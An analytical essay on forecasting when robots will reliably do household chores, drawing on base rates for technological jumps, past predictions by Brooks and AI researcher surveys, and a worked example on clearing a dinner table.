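Anyone planning around robots needs a date and some idea of how wrong it could be. A forecaster can provide both in four steps: name the ability and the success rate required, extend the best available trend with its error range, account for the chance of a jump, and add the delay before wide use. A forecast like "Robots will have their ChatGPT moment by 2028" gives no error range and doesn't define the event, so people could disagree about whether it had come true.

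### Base rates as probabilities

Nuño Sempere's survey of 50 technologies led him to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump, and a 1% chance per year for those that do. Over ten years this gives

$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.99^{10}) \approx 1\%$$

It is easy to forget the 10% and conclude that a jump has nearly a one in ten chance, which is ten times too high. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to about 30% and 2% a year:

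$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.98^{10}) \approx 5.5\%$$

He made this adjustment in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. He based it on his experience as a forecaster rather than on a formula, and warned that more thought might change the result substantially.

The general figure of 10% should probably be lower for a technology that has already gone a long time without a big jump. Robots have worked in factories since 1961. If they had a 1% chance of a big jump each year, the chance of one by now would have been 48%. None has happened, which lowers the 10% to between 5% and 6%, and the chance of a jump in the next decade to about 0.5%.

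Neither of Sempere's figures applies directly to robots. The AI figure covers a field whose recent gains have improved robots' planning much more than their grip. The general figure covers technologies of every kind and counts only jumps worth at least a hundred years of steady progress. But a robot that is six years of steady progress away from doing a job needs an advance worth only six years, which AI Impacts wouldn't count as even a moderate jump. Small advances are more common than huge ones, so in this respect the general figure is too low.

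### How past forecasts have done

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year. He reviewed them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The table lists the main predictions about robots and his view of where each one stands.

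| Ability | Prediction made in 2018 | Position in 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Getting around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration |
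| Helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No robot does even one of them again and again |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Still open |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major American city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something similar, with remote human help |

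None of the home robots Brooks made predictions about has arrived before the date he gave. But a "no earlier than" prediction also comes true if the robot never arrives. Brooks has already marked his prediction about elderly care as correct, while saying that the real date is "much, much further away". His record is good evidence that such robots don't arrive early, but it doesn't help much in predicting when they will arrive.

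In January 2026 Brooks judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected more progress on robots for homes and deliveries, and had assumed that governments would foresee the shortage of carers and pay for the basic research. Outside robotics, he had thought electric cars might reach 30% of American car sales in 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket exceeded his expectations the most. Its launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which shows that complicated hardware can sometimes spread quickly once it works.

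Robotaxis were the other case where events moved faster than he expected. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted, and that it arrived eight years early. Because the cars can ask people for help, he puts this in a category he invented for such cases, "hemming and hawing", rather than counting it as a plain error. That is convenient for him. But for his prediction that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, he now counts cars with remote help, which makes it harder for him to be right.

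Car and technology executives made much larger errors in the opposite direction, and none of their 18 predictions due by 2025 came true. They had cars to sell or investors to please. Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some work.

AI researchers have less to sell, and AI Impacts has surveyed them about robots since 2016. That year, the median researcher gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker by about the start of 2022, and a 90% chance by 2026. Robots can now fold T-shirts, but no company has shown one that matches a shop worker's speed on a mixed pile. The same survey's forecast for running was almost exactly right. Respondents gave even odds that by 2026 a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.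 In April 2026 Honor's self-steering robot ran the Beijing half-marathon at a pace that would take it through five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human record.

Later surveys kept putting laundry folding several years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked 16 researchers in 2019 how likely it was within ten years. Their median answer was 55%, but individual answers ranged from 10% to 100%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and as a group they again gave it at least a 50% chance within ten years.

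Part of this apparent delay comes from how the survey questions were worded. The 2016 dates come from researchers who named a year for each probability, while the researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a probability for a fixed year, which usually produces later forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform people at every task, the answers to one form of the question put the even-odds date 17 years away, and the answers to the other put it 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116. The surveys also define a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year, so outsiders can't be certain that a forecast has failed.

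Benjie Holson erred the other way, because one company did most of his first list of household tasks much sooner than he had expected.

Apart from the one about robotaxis, the forecasts that robots met or beat required only one good performance, such as a race or an uncut video. When progress was slower than forecast, the forecast usually required a robot to work at human speed, or reliably in ordinary homes.

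### A worked example: clearing the table

Suppose a robot has to clear the table after a family dinner, load the dishwasher and wipe the table. None of its training data came from that home. It has half an hour for a job that would take a person about five minutes, gets no remote help, and fails if it breaks or forgets anything. It must succeed 95% of the time, which for a family that eats together every night means about one failure every three weeks.

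Nobody has published a trend for this task, so the forecast has to borrow or assume nearly everything.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the end of 2026 | 25% | Assumed. About half of Physical Intelligence's 52% on Holson's tasks, most of which had training examples of their own |
| Time for failures to halve | 15 months, with an 80% chance of between 7.5 and 30 | Borrowed from Tesla's driving system, where estimates run from about 12 to 20 months, with a wider range |
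| Chance that robots level off below 95% | 20% | Assumed |
| Chance of a jump | 30% that one ever comes, then 2% a year | Borrowed from Sempere's figures for AI |
| Time from laboratory to product | 2 years, possibly 1 to 5 | Assumed |
| Sales after that | 50,000 in the first year, doubling annually | Assumed |

If the robot makes an average of $f$ fatal mistakes per table, and they occur independently, its success rate is $e^{-f}$. To go from a 25% success rate to 95%, the robot has to reduce $f$ from 1.39 to 0.051. That is a 27-fold reduction, or 4.8 halvings. At 15 months per halving, it would take six years and reach 95% at the end of 2032. The range for the halving time puts the date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2038.

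The halving time affects the forecast date much more than the starting point does. If the true success rate today were 10% instead of 25%, the date would be 11 months later, but if failures took twice as long to halve, it would be six years later. The borrowed rate also assumes that engineers keep finding better methods and hardware. More demonstrations of the same kind probably wouldn't be enough, since Shi and colleagues gained little from extra data. This reliance on better methods and hardware is the main reason for the 20% chance of levelling off.

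The next table shows the chance that a robot reaches 95% by each date. I assumed that the halving time is lognormal, so half the rate is as likely as double, and that a jump would be big enough to take the robot to 95%.

| By the end of | Trend alone | Allowing for levelling off | Adding a possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 2031 | 37% | 29% | 31% |
| 2036 | 83% | 66% | 68% |
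| 2041 | 95% | 76% | 78% |

The combined chance passes 50% in late 2033. The possible jump adds only about two percentage points at any date.

A change of slope could matter more than a jump. Suppose that at the end of 2028 failures began to halve twice as fast, as may have happened with Tesla's driving system. The remaining four years would shrink to two. If this has a one in four chance of happening, it brings the expected date forward by six months. A jump has a 3.4% chance of happening before the end of 2032 and would save three years on average, so it brings the expected date forward by about five weeks. The one in four is a guess, but even a 5% chance of the faster rate would have as much effect as the jump. I haven't added a change of slope to the table because the wide range for the halving time already allows for some of it.

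The last step is the delay before wide use, which here means a robot in one American home in ten, or about 13 million robots. If it takes two years to turn a laboratory result into a product, and sales then double annually from 50,000, the delay is about ten years, which puts wide use around late 2043. If the product took one year and sales tripled annually, the delay would be just under seven years. If the product took five years and sales grew by half each year, it would be about 17 years. Combining the earliest date for the laboratory result with the shortest delay gives late 2036, and combining the latest date with the longest delay gives the end of 2055.

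The delay could be much shorter if families already owned suitable robots, bought for other reasons, that needed only a software update to do the task. It could also be longer, because a robot that clears tables perfectly may still cost more than a family will pay to avoid five minutes' work.

### Forecasts now on record

Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, gives the best-known pessimistic forecast: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." The forecast is about what robots can do in real use, so a laboratory demonstration wouldn't refute it. But "pathetic" has no measurable threshold, and Brooks has since added that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so a robot with simple grippers might clear tables reliably in 2033 without proving him wrong.

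Some Chinese robot makers expect much faster progress. Gao Yang of the robotics company Spirit AI expects robots to reach a stage like GPT-3 by mid-2027. GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of tasks but made many mistakes, and it came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so his forecast could come true while robots are still too unreliable for a restaurant. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing put his own 80% threshold two to three years away, which means August 2029 at the latest. His forecast is easier to check than Gao's, but he hasn't published a list of tasks, and the result depends on whether the list contains mostly easy tasks, such as those with towels, or hard ones, such as those with buckles.

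On the forecasting website Metaculus, a question about the first general AI system includes a test for robots. Given suitable hardware and instructions, the system must assemble a detailed one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari racing car. This takes dexterity, but one successful demonstration is enough. The same system must also pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, so the forecast date for the whole question is a poor guide to when robots will be able to build the model car.

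The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a robot an even chance of installing the electrical wiring in a new home by about 2040. The robot would get a one-sentence description of the job and the information a human electrician would have, then work without help. This task resembles real paid work more closely than most robot milestones do, and its date is among the latest in the survey.

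The least plausible forecast is that 10% of American households will have robots by 2030, a prediction Brooks cites from the head of a humanoid company. If companies ship about 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, shipments would have to nearly quadruple every year to reach that level, even if every robot went to an American home.

Gao's forecast for 2027 and Brooks's for 2036 could both be right, because Gao is describing a range of tasks that robots can attempt, while Brooks is comparing the dexterity of robots in daily use with that of human hands.

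### What would change the estimate

The most useful evidence would be a success rate measured by someone who doesn't sell the robot, on tasks and in homes absent from the training data. The table shows the worked example's predictions for clearing tables.

| End of | Failures halve every 7.5 months | Every 15 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 63% | 45% | 35% |
| 2028 | 86% | 63% | 45% |
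| 2029 | 95% | 77% | 55% |

Testing a robot in 100 unfamiliar homes would give a success rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which would be precise enough to tell the three rates apart by the end of 2028. The 25% starting point is only an assumption, so testers should also measure the success rate now.

Companies could use their own records to publish how long their robots work, on average, between failures. A robot that needs half an hour per table and succeeds 25% of the time makes a mistake it can't recover from about every 22 minutes. At 95%, it works for nearly ten hours between such mistakes. Every rescue by a remote operator should count as a failure, because otherwise a company could improve its figure by hiring more operators.

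Longer tasks would show whether robots can keep going and recover from mistakes. In the worked example, a robot today has an even chance of finishing a chore that takes a person two and a half minutes. By the time it clears 95% of tables, it should have an even chance of finishing one that takes a person over an hour. If robots could finish half of their hour-long chores much sooner than that, they would probably have learned to correct their own errors, and the forecast date should be earlier.

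The amount of data needed for each new task is the best early sign of a change in the rate of improvement. If outside laboratories confirm Generalist's and Skild AI's claims of learning from one demonstration, and do so for tasks that depend on touch, such as fastening a buckle, I expect failures to halve much faster than every 15 months. If warehouse robots still need retraining for every new product in 2028, I expect failures to halve more slowly than that.

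A faster sprint or another impressive video should hardly change the estimate, because neither tests these things. Test results could change it a lot. Suppose the starting point of 25% is right. If testers at the end of 2028 saw a robot clear 85 tables out of 100, failures would have been halving about every eight months, and we would expect the 95% robot in early 2030. If it cleared only 40, failures would have been halving about every 40 months, and we would expect the 95% robot in the early 2040s.
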